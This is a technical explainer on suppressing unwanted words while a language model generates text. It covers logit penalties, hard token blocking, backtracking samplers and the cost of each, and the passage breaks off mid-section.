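# Soft logit penalties and hard token blocking: suppressing harmful text while a language model writes

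## How a model chooses its next word, and where the choice can be changed

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers who offer one to the public usually want to keep some kinds of text out of its answers, such as insults, slurs or instructions for hurting someone. They can train the model further on better examples, or they can leave the trained model unchanged and intervene as it picks each word. Developers commonly intervene in four ways. They can lower the model's scores for unwanted words, forbid those words outright, hold the whole output to a formal rule, or shift the internal activations from which the model computes its scores.

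### From text to scores

A model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each has an ID number in a fixed vocabulary. A token is about four characters long, according to a rule of thumb in Google Cloud's *GenerationConfig*, the reference page for the settings of Google's Gemini models. A token can include a space, so the same word can have more than one ID. In OpenAI's *Using logit bias to define token probability*, the word "time" has the ID 2435, but with a space in front it has the ID 640. The model scores the two separately, which makes lists of forbidden words harder to write.

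At each step the model takes everything written so far and computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, write this as

z = f(x)

where x is the text so far, f is the trained model and z is the full list of logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the list into probabilities:

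P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, then divides each value by the total so that they sum to one. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, because a constant added to all of them cancels in the division. A gap of 1 makes one token about 2.7 times as probable as another, and a gap of 0.69 makes it twice as probable.

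An invented case will serve from here on. After some prefix, a model with a vocabulary of only six tokens gives these scores:

| Next token | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 2.08 | 8 | 0.40 |
| moron | 1.39 | 4 | 0.20 |
| fool | 0.69 | 2 | 0.10 |
| person | 1.10 | 3 | 0.15 |
| friend | 0.69 | 2 | 0.10 |
| colleague | 0.00 | 1 | 0.05 |

The exponentials sum to 20, so "idiot" has a probability of 8/20, or 0.40. The three insults together have a probability of 0.70. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

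### From scores to a choice

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text by choosing one token at a time. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token.

next token = argmaxᵥ P(v)

In this example, greedy decoding picks "idiot" every time. Sampling instead draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so 100 runs would produce about 70 insults.

Most systems that sample also reshape the distribution first. Temperature, T, divides every logit before the softmax:

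P_T(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σᵤ exp(z(u)/T)

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps and favours the leading token, while one above 1 narrows them. Two other settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. The remaining probabilities must then be rescaled to sum to 1, which is called renormalisation. With k = 3, the remaining tokens are "idiot", "moron" and "person", whose probabilities total 0.75, so the insults' share rises from 0.60 to 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

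None of these is a safety tool, though people sometimes lower the temperature to get tamer output. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the words that were already likely, which in the example are insults. At T = 0.5 the probability of an insult rises from 0.70 to 0.86, and at T = 2 it falls only to 0.60.

### Measuring how far a change goes

Any interference replaces the model's distribution P with some other distribution Q. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

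D(Q‖P) = Σᵥ Q(v) ln(Q(v)/P(v))

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a change shifts the model's next-token probabilities. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. Identical distributions give zero. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. In the example, setting the temperature to 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.15 nats. Greedy choice, which always picks the most likely token, gives ln(1/0.40) = 0.92 nats because that token's original probability was 0.40. The expected divergences at each step add up over a response, so 0.15 nats at each of 100 steps comes to 15 nats.

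The order of Q and P matters because if the original distribution comes first, a single removed token makes the result infinite, and the measure is useless for judging hard blocks. With the changed distribution first, a removed token adds nothing to the sum.

KL divergence measures how much a method disturbs the model, but not whether the disturbance did any good. Suppose one intervention moves 0.10 of probability from "idiot" to "friend", and another moves 0.10 from "idiot" to "fool". Both changes score exactly 0.05 nats, because "friend" and "fool" started out equally probable. But the first cuts the total probability of insults to 0.60, while the second leaves it at 0.70. A fair test therefore has to report both the KL divergence and the change in the probability of harmful words.

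### Four places to intervene

An and colleagues sort steering methods by whether they act on the model's parameters (through training), its activations, or its logits. Three of the four methods that need no training act on the logits after the model computes them and before the softmax.

A **soft penalty** subtracts a finite amount λ from the logit of each unwanted token, so that z′(v) = z(v) − λ. This lowers the token's odds against any unpenalised token by a factor of e^λ, so the token becomes rarer but remains possible. An and colleagues instead add a constant to the logits of tokens that are statistically typical of a desired style, but only if those tokens are already among the model's likeliest candidates. Their best results on a reading-level task came with a constant of 1.5, which suggests that a small change can be useful. The method requires either access to the full logits or an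 API setting (a control that the provider exposes to outside programs).

A **hard block**, or mask, sets a token's logit to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the model cannot choose that token, and the softmax divides all the probability among the others. A hard block needs the same access as a soft penalty, though an API setting with a finite range can only approximate it.

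**Constrained decoding** also uses hard blocks, but the list of blocked tokens changes at every step. The developer sets a formal rule for the whole output, such as that it must be valid JSON (a standard format for structured data). At each step, a program blocks every token that can no longer lead to a valid result. To enforce any rule they choose, developers need access to the full logits at every step. Several providers offer a ready-made version in which the developer supplies only a schema, a description of the fields the output must contain. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, also documents a tool for the GPT-5 series that accepts a grammar written by the developer.

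**Activation steering** acts before the model computes any logits. As a model processes text, each of its layers passes on a long list of numbers, its activations. Steering adds a vector to that list, h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation, v is a direction associated with some behaviour and α is the strength. It can instead remove the part of h that points along v. One way to find v is to subtract the activations on one set of prompts from those on an opposite set. Steering shifts every logit computed afterwards, including those of words that nobody thought to list. The developer needs the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and has to run it on machines under their own control. An and colleagues, who propose a rival method, reasonably warn that steering depends on choosing the right layer for each architecture and can damage fluency or reasoning.

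Some APIs let developers read the scores as log probabilities for the most likely tokens, and OpenAI's returns at most 20 per position. Developers can use these to estimate how close a model came to writing an insult, but reading the scores does not prevent one.

### Who can still set a logit bias

Developers without access to the model's weights can apply the first two methods directly through a setting named `logit_bias`. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the developer sends a list of token IDs, each with a number from −100 to 100, and the system adds that number to the token's logit before sampling. Values between −1 and 1 slightly change the token's chance of being chosen, while −100 should ban the token and 100 should make it the only one chosen.

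The ban is a very large soft penalty. It multiplies a token's odds by e^−100, about 4 × 10^−44, which is effectively zero as long as some reasonable token escapes the penalty. If all six tokens in the example get a bias of −100, the constant cancels and the insults' probability stays at 0.70. OpenAI says on its current help page that −100 "strongly discourages" the tokens, and that the word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens.

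It is less clear which models still accept `logit_bias`. OpenAI's reference page lists the setting beside an example request to GPT-6.2 Astra, but warns that support differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through hidden intermediate text before they answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log probabilities unless they switch reasoning off. Developers cannot do that with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, nor, according to OpenAI's reasoning guide, with GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. *Using GPT-6* does not mention `logit_bias` in its migration advice, but Microsoft lists it among the settings that reasoning models on Azure do not support, on a page that covers models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI's strongest models therefore probably no longer accept `logit_bias`. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are more likely to accept it because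 they can run with reasoning off.

Anthropic has a compatibility layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's models call Claude instead, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer silently ignores `logit_bias`. A developer who moves a working block list to Claude this way gets no error message and no blocking. By contrast, Claude 4.7 and later models return an error for any temperature below 1. Developers can test the bias setting on any provider by giving one harmless token a bias of +100. If the model still writes normal sentences, the setting has no effect.

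Google Cloud's list of Gemini settings has no field for a logit bias. Google has also been withdrawing coarser controls, and Firebase, its platform for app developers, describes temperature, top-k and top-p as deprecated and ignored on newer Gemini models. The largest closed providers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all still let developers fix the structure of the output with a schema, but they give developers little control over its vocabulary.

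Some other services still offer the setting. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and its *Parameters* page documents the setting with the same range of −100 to 100, though support depends on the provider behind each model. Nous Research lists the setting for GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model that it hosts. LiteLLM, a library that translates OpenAI-style requests for other providers, includes a function that returns the supported settings for a given model and provider. All four methods are available to anyone who runs a model on their own hardware.

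### Words and meanings

OpenAI's help page illustrates `logit_bias` with the prompt "To make soup, you'll need a". If the developer sets "pot" to −100, the model might write "saucepan" instead, which is fine for a recipe. If the developer blocked "idiot" the same way and the model wrote "moron", the setting would have worked just as well, but the reader would be no better off.

Early experiments on real text found the same weakness. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2, a small model by present standards, the opening halves of 100,000 sentences from the web and sampled 25 continuations of each. An automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful comments likely to drive people out of a discussion. When the opening was itself toxic, at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic 88% of the time. They then set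 the probability of every word on a public list of profanity and slurs to zero, and the figure fell to 81%. Gehman and colleagues note that such classifiers rely heavily on swearwords, so the scores probably overstate the benefit of a filter that removes them.

Soft penalties and hard blocks act on tokens, so they can make a particular string rare or impossible. But a harmful meaning can be expressed in many ways, and how much of it they remove, and how much reappears in other words, is an open question.

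## Blocking words outright: word lists, masks and backtracking

Hard blocking takes several steps, though it looks like the simplest of the four methods. The developer has to choose which words to block and, because a model writes in tokens, find every way it can spell those words in tokens and decide at which token to stop it. A mistake at any step lets a blocked word through or blocks harmless words too.

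### Choosing the words

A word list works best when the word itself is harmful, as a slur is. It does little against dangerous instructions, which consist mostly of ordinary words such as "mix" and "heat". A list also treats every use of a word alike, so a developer who blocks "kill" to prevent threats also stops the model from explaining how to kill weeds. Lists of slurs can suppress harmless text by and about the minorities those slurs target, and this effect needs to be tested separately.

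Developers can start from a published list, as Gehman and colleagues did with profanity and slurs. They can also count which words a model overuses. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, did this for clichés, the stock phrases that make text recognisable as a machine's work. They had each model write 2,000 pieces of fiction and compared the frequency of each word or phrase p with its frequency in human writing:

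ρ(p) = f_model(p) / f_human(p)

The name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often in the output of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, as in human text. Paech and colleagues required each pattern on the ban list to appear in responses to at least three different prompts, to keep out the names of one story's characters. Their software can also repeat the count after the first ban to find new clichés that have replaced the old ones.

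The same ratio could also work for harmful text, with a model's harmful answers in the numerator and its acceptable ones in the denominator, though Paech and colleagues did not try this. They recommend that a person review any list before it is used, because an automatic count can flag legitimate dialect.

### Finding every form of a word

A word often has a separate ID for the form with a leading space, and it is easy to forget to ban that form. Lightrun's *Does the 'bad_words_ids' argument in the "generate function" works?* reproduces a 2021 exchange in which a programmer tried to ban "entire" and "save" in GPT-2 but listed only the forms without a space. The model wrote the same sentence as before, including both words. Once the list included the spaced forms, both words disappeared.

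Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, part of the manual for a widely used library of open models, therefore tells developers to convert their list with a leading space. This catches a word in mid-sentence but can miss it straight after a bracket or an opening quotation mark, so a careful list includes both forms. Capitals and inflections add more entries. Covering "idiot", "idiots" and "idiotic" in lower case, with an initial capital and in full capitals, each with and without a leading space, takes 18 strings.

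The `bad_words` setting in vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, can fail to block a word that follows a space. It converts each word both with and without a leading space, but according to vLLM's source code, it keeps the spaced form only if that form begins with a different token and has the same number of tokens as the unspaced one. For example, a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) may have a single token for "idiot" with a space in front but cut the unspaced word in two. vLLM then blocks only the unspaced form, and the model can still use the spaced one mid-sentence. Typing the space into the list does not help because vLLM strips it before converting the word. The developer can instead give the spaced token a bias of −100 through `logit_bias`, which vLLM also supports.

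A model can also build a word out of smaller tokens. In *Using Finite State Machine (FSM) and Rollback Mechanism*, Clay (2024) searched the vocabulary of Gemma 2, another open Google model, for every token sequence that spells "talk" or "listen". The search found 16 for "talk", including "tal" + "k" and "t" + "alk", and 64 for "listen".

A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps between letters, and a tokenizer may or may not split the word at each one, so there are up to 2^(n−1) spellings. An optional leading space doubles that to 2^n. Gemma 2 has a token for every fragment of both words, so their totals reach the maximum, 2^4 = 16 and 2^6 = 64. A ten-letter word could have 1,024 spellings, not counting capitalized variants.

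Most of these spellings are very improbable because the training text nearly always uses the tokenizer's standard one. But blocking the standard spelling redistributes its probability among the remaining options, including the other spellings.

### Where to stop the word

Once the developer has the list, they can block a word's first token, block the token that would complete it, or let the model write the whole word and then go back and block the first token. The choice matters for every word longer than one token.

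**A first-token ban** blocks a word or phrase by forbidding its first token at every step of the response, which also blocks other words that start with that token. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer may split into "cat" + "atonic". Banning "cat" to stop "catatonic" also stops the model from writing the word "cat". Banning the phrase "voice barely above a whisper" by its first token removes "voice" from the model's vocabulary. Blocking every spelling of a word forbids even more tokens. Clay's 64 spellings of "listen" include "list" + "en" and "l" + "isten", so a developer who blocked the first token of each would also forbid the word "list" and the token for the letter l.

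Developers who have only `logit_bias` cannot make a ban depend on the preceding text, but they can choose which token of a word to ban. If "catatonic" is split into "cat" and "atonic", they can ban "atonic", which begins far fewer other words than "cat" does.

**A completing-token ban** blocks a word only at its last token. vLLM blocks one-token words at every step. For a longer word, it compares the latest tokens with the beginning of the word and sets the final token's logit to minus infinity only if they match. If "catatonic" is banned and splits into "cat" and "atonic", "cat" stays available and vLLM blocks "atonic" only directly after it.

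By then, however, the model has written the beginning of the word and has to continue from there. Hugging Face warns that output can get "stuck" this way, and gives an example where it happens across words. GPT-2 continues "The full name of Donald is Donald" with "J. Trump Jr". With a penalty of 10 on "Trump", which cuts its odds by a factor of about 22,000, GPT-2 writes "J. Donald", because the "J." is already in place. Hugging Face suggests beam search, which keeps several unfinished versions of the text and picks the best as a whole. With four versions, the name becomes "Donald Rumsfeld".

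**Backtracking** lets the model finish the word and then undoes it. Paech and colleagues' Antislop sampler records the tokens and their probabilities as the model writes, and searches the text for listed patterns. When it finds one, it returns to the position of the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability at that position only, and draws again.

An invented example shows how the methods differ. Let a be the probability that the next token is "cat", and b the probability that "atonic" follows "cat". After "The vet examined the", a is 0.30 and b is 0.001. After "The patient lay still, almost", a is 0.10 and b is 0.98. The table gives the probability that the model writes "cat" followed by anything except "atonic", which the block isn't meant to prevent.

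| Method | Formula | After "The vet examined the" | After "The patient lay still, almost" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block | a(1 − b) | 0.300 | 0.002 |
| First-token ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Completing-token ban | a | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Backtracking, hard ban | a(1 − b) | 0.300 | 0.002 |

The first-token ban keeps cats out of the vet's sentence to prevent a word that had a probability of 0.0003. The completing-token ban doesn't affect the vet's sentence, but it damages the patient's. One time in ten, the model writes "cat" and then has to continue with something that originally had a 2% chance, so odd continuations become 50 times as common. Backtracking leaves both figures unchanged and moves the probability of "catatonic" to words the model could have written in its place.

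Backtracking can also match text instead of token IDs, so developers don't have to find every spelling of a banned word. The Antislop sampler ignores capitalization and matches only whole words, so a ban on "cat" does not affect "cation". It also accepts regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters. Paech and colleagues used these to remove every sentence of the form "It's not X, it's Y" from one small model's output. A developer could use them to block other text with a predictable format, such as card numbers.

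Clay combines backtracking with the list of token spellings. When a user asked "Can we talk?", Gemma 2 first wrote an offer "to listen and help". With "listen" on the list, the program stepped back and the model wrote "I'm here to help you with whatever you need." This worked because "listen" with a leading space is a single token. Clay's published code always steps back exactly one token, so for a word made of several tokens it would block the last one and leave the earlier ones in the text.

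Backtracking needs more access to the model than a block list does. The Antislop sampler needs either a local model or an interface that can continue a given text and return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so it can't be used with reasoning models that no longer return log probabilities. A service that streams text also has to hold back the last few words, or the reader will see the forbidden phrase before the sampler removes it.

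### Adjusting the strength of the ban

A strict ban can produce nonsense where no other word fits, as when a user asks for an essay on tapestries and "tapestry" is on the list. Paech and colleagues therefore made the strength of their ban adjustable. After stepping back, the sampler multiplies the first token's probability by a factor that depends on a setting s between 0 and 1:

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

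At s = 0 the token's probability is unchanged, and at s = 1 the token becomes ten billion times less likely. This is a soft penalty of about 23s on the token's logit, since ln(10^10) is about 23. The sampler applies it only where a listed pattern has just appeared.

The min-p filter then removes every token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most likely token's. In an example from Paech and colleagues, s is 0.2 and the fraction is 0.1. The model has written "The art of", and the next token is "Tapestry" with probability 0.99 or "Mural" with probability 0.0005. The ban cuts the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.99 × 10^(−2) = 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely as "Tapestry", so the filter removes it and the sampler writes "Tapestry" anyway. The sampler then ignores that occurrence, because otherwise it would backtrack forever.

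The outcome changes quickly as s rises. If "Mural" and "Tapestry" are the only two candidates, "Mural" first passes the filter at s = 0.23, and the filter removes "Tapestry" above s = 0.43. At s = 0.4 both remain, and "Tapestry" has about a 17% chance of being chosen.

Paech and colleagues also tested the setting with prompts that required a listed phrase exactly three times in a story. At s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of listed patterns from ordinary stories but still allowed the phrase when the prompt required it. This works well for clichés but not for slurs, because developers most need to block a slur when a user explicitly requests it. A list meant to prevent harm therefore needs s = 1.

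Even then, one of the tool's other settings can undo the ban. In the configuration that Paech and colleagues published, the program leaves a listed pattern in place if it finds no coherent replacement. Developers can switch on a stricter mode, in which the program relaxes its sampling filters one after another until it finds a permitted token or runs out of candidates. Because even this mode can fail, searching the finished text for the listed words is an easy precaution.

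### What a block guarantees

Blocking token IDs guarantees that the listed ID sequences will not appear, but the same word can still appear in a spelling the developer missed. Blocking text, with a hard ban and a final search, guarantees that the listed strings will not appear, whichever tokens the model uses to build them.

Blocking a word doesn't guarantee that the model will stop expressing its meaning. In Hugging Face's example, GPT-2 ends a sentence about a cake with "a bit of a mess". With "mess" on the list, it writes "a bit of a surprise" instead, which is no longer a criticism. But the model may just as well pick a synonym, such as "moron" for "idiot". Paech and colleagues cite a 2023 machine translation benchmark in which Jon and colleagues note that models also get around bans with small spelling changes and closely related word forms.

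### The cost of long lists

Paech and colleagues measured how blocking affects writing quality, using lists longer than most safety lists would be. They compiled lists of about 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 overused patterns and applied them to Gemma 3 12B in four ways: a first-token ban with a logit bias of −100, the backtracking sampler, and two forms of fine-tuning, which train the model itself to avoid the patterns. The model wrote 1,000 stories for each condition, and GPT-5 graded them out of 100 for spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. Without any ban, the model scored 67.8.

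With 8,000 patterns, the first-token ban lowered the writing score to 28 and filled the stories with repetition, misspellings and incoherent sentences. Paech and colleagues judge the method already unusable at 2,000 patterns. Backtracking removed every listed pattern from the stories, even with the longest list, and the stories scored slightly higher than the originals.

The fine-tuning results lay in between. Paech and colleagues compared their own method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. FTPO trains the model at the places where the sampler had to backtrack. It teaches the model to prefer several acceptable tokens to the one that began the cliché, while keeping all other logits close to their original values.

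| Training method and list size | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO barely changed the quality of the writing, but 8% to 17% of the patterns remained. On Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, a third remained with a list of only 1,000. Fine-tuning can make a word rare, but unlike a hard block, it does not rule the word out.

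Backtracking scores well but slows generation. With 1,000 forbidden patterns, the sampler produced 69% less text per second, so the same story takes about 3 times as long. With 8,000, it produced 96% less, so the story takes about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures. Part of the slowdown comes from their software, which generates text in chunks and searches each chunk only once it is complete, so it discards whatever followed a forbidden phrase.

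A list of slurs would probably slow a model much less than the patterns Paech and colleagues blocked. The sampler loses time each time it backtracks, and they chose those patterns because the model used them constantly. A well-trained model seldom starts to write a slur in ordinary conversation. The slowdown would be greater when users try to provoke one.

The experiment shows that the effect on writing quality depends heavily on where the block is applied. The same list badly damaged the model's writing under a first-token ban and did it no harm under backtracking. The experiment doesn't show that blocking makes a model safer, because it targeted clichés, and Paech and colleagues leave toxic text to future work. Almost any replacement for a cliché counts as a success, but blocking an insult fails if the model writes a synonym instead. The grader may also have scored the stories higher for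 having fewer clichés, an advantage that would not carry over to blocking slurs.

### Blocking the preferred word every time

Blocking words might damage a model's reasoning as well as its style, because a model works out many answers step by step in writing. Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoding-Level Taboo* by blocking the model's most likely words. Whenever the top candidate would start a new word, their program masks the top i candidates, and the model writes the next one. The model then finishes that word without masking. In the six-token example, i = 1 removes "idiot" and the model writes "moron", while i = 3 also removes "moron" and "person".

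This is far harsher than any word list, because Kamijo and colleagues interfere at nearly every word, harmful or not, while a list interferes only when a listed word comes up, which may never happen in a response. Their results therefore show roughly the worst effect that blocking at the start of words can have.

They measured the damage on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Their main measure, retention, is the share of problems solved without the block that the model still solves with the block. They compared base models, which are trained only to continue text, with tuned versions, which are trained further to follow instructions.

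| Model | Base, top 1 blocked | Tuned, top 1 blocked | Tuned, top 8 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% | about 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% | 93% | 74% |

The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Tuning helped a great deal in every family except Llama, and there it helped at a larger size. Llama-3.1-70B kept 36% of its accuracy as a base model and 75% when tuned. Larger models generally kept more of their accuracy, but the tuned Qwen2.5-72B kept 85%, less than the 32B model. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. If the trend holds, a current model should keep more of its accuracy, and an occasional block from a word list should hardly affect its arithmetic.

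A lighter disturbance does not explain the advantage of tuned models. Kamijo and colleagues measured each forced change by how much less probable the new token was than the preferred one:

ΔS = log₂(P(preferred) / P(chosen))

Replacing "idiot" (probability 0.40) with "moron" (0.20) lowers the word's log-probability by log₂(0.40/0.20) = 1 bit. Outside the Llama family, each change lowered log-probability more in tuned models than in base models, because the tuned models' probabilities were more concentrated on their first choices. These tuned models still solved more of the problems.

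Kamijo and colleagues read 64 problems that the tuned Llama-3.1-8B solved normally but failed under the block. Most often the model never reached an answer or fell into a loop, and a single wrong sum was seldom the cause. In one problem it should have averaged 30 and 20 to get 25, but it kept halving 60 and then 30. Even when models worked around the block successfully, they took longer to answer. With one candidate blocked, answers averaged about 1.4 times their usual length. With eight blocked, the tuned OLMo and Gemma models wrote between 2.4 and 2.9 times as much as usual.

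Kamijo and colleagues also tested blocking in the middle of words, on 100 of the problems. When they masked the top two candidates there, all four model families solved between 1% and 5% of the problems. The tuned Gemma-3-12B solved 1%, although it solved 81% under a heavier block at the start of words. A model that cannot start with its preferred word can usually find another, but halfway through a word there may be only one sensible way to finish it. A completing-token ban also blocks the model mid-word, but only for listed words. The result is a good reason to prefer backtracking, which moves the change to the start of the word or phrase.

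Computer code was the only kind of text in which no model could work around the block. On HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks in Python, every model scored zero at every strength of the block, except that Llama-3.1-8B solved one task. Python has no synonym for `def` or `return`, so a program without them does not run. An ordinary word list can cause the same failure on a smaller scale. For example, "kill" is also the name of the standard Unix command for stopping a program, and a synonym would not work in its place. Developers of coding assistants should therefore apply a word list to the explanations but not to the code.

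## Penalising words without forbidding them: how large, and when

A soft penalty still lets the model use an unwanted word where the context makes it a strong fit, much as Paech and colleagues' adjustable ban allowed a cliché that the prompt required. But the word will also sometimes appear where the developer doesn't want it, so the developer has to decide how large to make the penalty and where in a response to apply it.

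### What a penalty does to the odds

Let b be the total probability of the unwanted tokens, and let L be the amount the developer subtracts from each of their logits. (The first section called this amount λ, but the papers below use that letter for something else.) Subtracting L multiplies the exponential of each unwanted token by e^−L and leaves the others as they were. After the softmax divides everything by the new total, the unwanted tokens have a share of

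b′ = b·exp(−L) / (b·exp(−L) + 1 − b)

The penalty multiplies the old odds, b/(1 − b), by e^−L to give the new odds, b′/(1 − b′). As L grows, e^−L approaches zero, so b′ does too, and every other token's probability approaches its old value divided by 1 − b. A hard block gives exactly these limiting probabilities.

In the six-token example, "idiot" has a probability of 0.40. With L = 2, e^−L is 0.135, and the new probability is 0.054/(0.054 + 0.60) = 0.083. The probabilities of the other five tokens all rise by the same factor, about 1.53, so half of the probability removed from "idiot" goes to "moron" and "fool".

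The KL divergence follows from the same quantities. If Z stands for the denominator b·exp(−L) + 1 − b, the penalty multiplies the probability of each unwanted token by e^−L/Z and that of every other token by 1/Z. Averaging the logarithms of these factors under the new distribution gives

D = −L·b′ − ln Z

For L = 2 this is −0.166 + 0.424 = 0.26 nats. For a block it is −ln(0.60) = 0.51 nats, about twice as much. The last column of the table gives the probability that "idiot" appears at least once if the same choice comes up ten times.

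| Penalty L | Probability of "idiot" | KL cost in nats | At least one use in ten chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.09 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.26 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.38 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.48 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.00003 | 0.51 | 0.03% |
| Hard block | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |

A penalty of 1 halves the probability of "idiot", with less than a fifth of the KL divergence from the model's original distribution that a block causes. Each further percentage point of probability removed adds more divergence than the last, about L/100 nats at a penalty of L.

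The same penalty has very different effects in different contexts. Suppose a model is completing the title of Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot* and gives the token "Idiot" a probability of 0.99. A penalty of 2 lowers that only to 0.93 and changes the distribution by 0.08 nats, whereas a block would change it by 4.6 nats and get the title wrong. This is the best argument for a soft penalty. But the penalty is just as weak when a user has asked for an insult so insistently that the model is 99% likely to write one.

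### Small chances add up

A remaining probability of 0.083 sounds low, but a long response may offer many chances. If the model reaches ten such points and the choices are independent, the probability of at least one "idiot" is

1 − (1 − 0.083)^10 ≈ 0.58

A developer can also work backwards from an acceptable risk. To keep the probability of any use over n chances below r, the share at each chance must be at most s = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/n). The required penalty is the difference between the old and new log-odds:

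L = ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(s/(1 − s))

Keeping the risk that the model writes "idiot" to 1% requires a penalty of 6.5 over ten chances and 11.1 over a thousand. Each tenfold increase in the number of chances adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, to the required penalty.

At L = 6.5 the KL divergence is 0.50 nats, against 0.51 for a block, so a penalty strong enough to make the word very unlikely distorts the model's choice almost as much as forbidding it. A penalty distorts the choice noticeably less than a block only if it is weak enough to let the word through occasionally. That may be acceptable for mild insults or overfamiliar language, but for a slur that must never appear, a penalty has almost no advantage over a block.

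This calculation is only approximate for real text. The probability of an insult is close to zero at most positions, and where it is higher, the chances are rarely independent, because a model that has written one insult is more likely to write another. The reliable measure is the share of finished responses that contain the word at least once, because many responses can contain an insult even when the average probability per token is small.

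### Why subtract from the logits?

There are many ways to make a word rarer, and subtracting from its logit has a precise justification. Suppose the developer gives every token a score r(v), higher for better tokens, and wants a distribution Q with a high average score that stays close to the model's own distribution P. One way to express the compromise is to maximise

E_Q[r] − β·D(Q‖P)

where E_Q[r] is the average score under Q and β sets the price of each nat of change. The best choice is

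Q*(v) = P(v)·exp(r(v)/β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1. Physicists call this form a Gibbs distribution, and applying it to a language model is exponential reweighting.

The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives it in two lines. Substituting the definition of Q* turns the quantity to maximise into

β·ln Z − β·D(Q‖Q*)

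The first term doesn't depend on Q. The second subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when Q equals Q*, so Q* is the unique best choice.

A soft penalty is the simplest case of exponential reweighting. If unwanted tokens score −1 and all others score 0, the reweighting subtracts 1/β from the logits of the unwanted tokens, so L = 1/β. At β = 0.5, the best penalty is therefore 2. It scores −0.21 on the example, compared with −0.26 for blocking "idiot" and −0.40 for changing nothing. The best penalty is larger at a lower β, which puts less weight on staying close to the model's original probabilities.

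Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves a companion result that does not require choosing β. Among all distributions with a given average score, the exponentially reweighted one has the smallest KL divergence from the original. Any other way of lowering the probability of "idiot" to 0.083 therefore moves the distribution further from the original. For example, giving all of the lost probability to "colleague" gives a KL divergence of 0.60 nats instead of 0.26.

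But that larger change leaves the total probability of insults at 0.38, while the flat penalty leaves it at 0.54. The proof guarantees only the smallest change to the model's probabilities for a given improvement in the chosen score, and a score that counts only "idiot" leaves out "moron". Much of the work on soft penalties aims to find a better score.

The same formula applies to whole responses and is well known from training. Dymetman traces it through physics, control theory and reinforcement learning, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models on human feedback largely rediscovered it. To use it during decoding, *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) derives the best distribution over whole responses and then applies the formula at each token. Applying it token by token does not generally produce that distribution, because an ordinary word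 can begin a harmful sentence. An exact method would have to score each token by everything that might follow it.

### Asking the model which words to penalise

A word list gives each word a fixed penalty, whatever the context. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021), an early alternative, uses the model itself to set the penalty at each step. The method runs the model twice, once on the ordinary text and once with a sentence in front that invites the unwanted behaviour, such as "The following text contains a threat:". Words that become more probable in the second run are probably the ones to avoid.

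For each token they take the difference

Δ = P(token | ordinary text) − P(token | text with the invitation)

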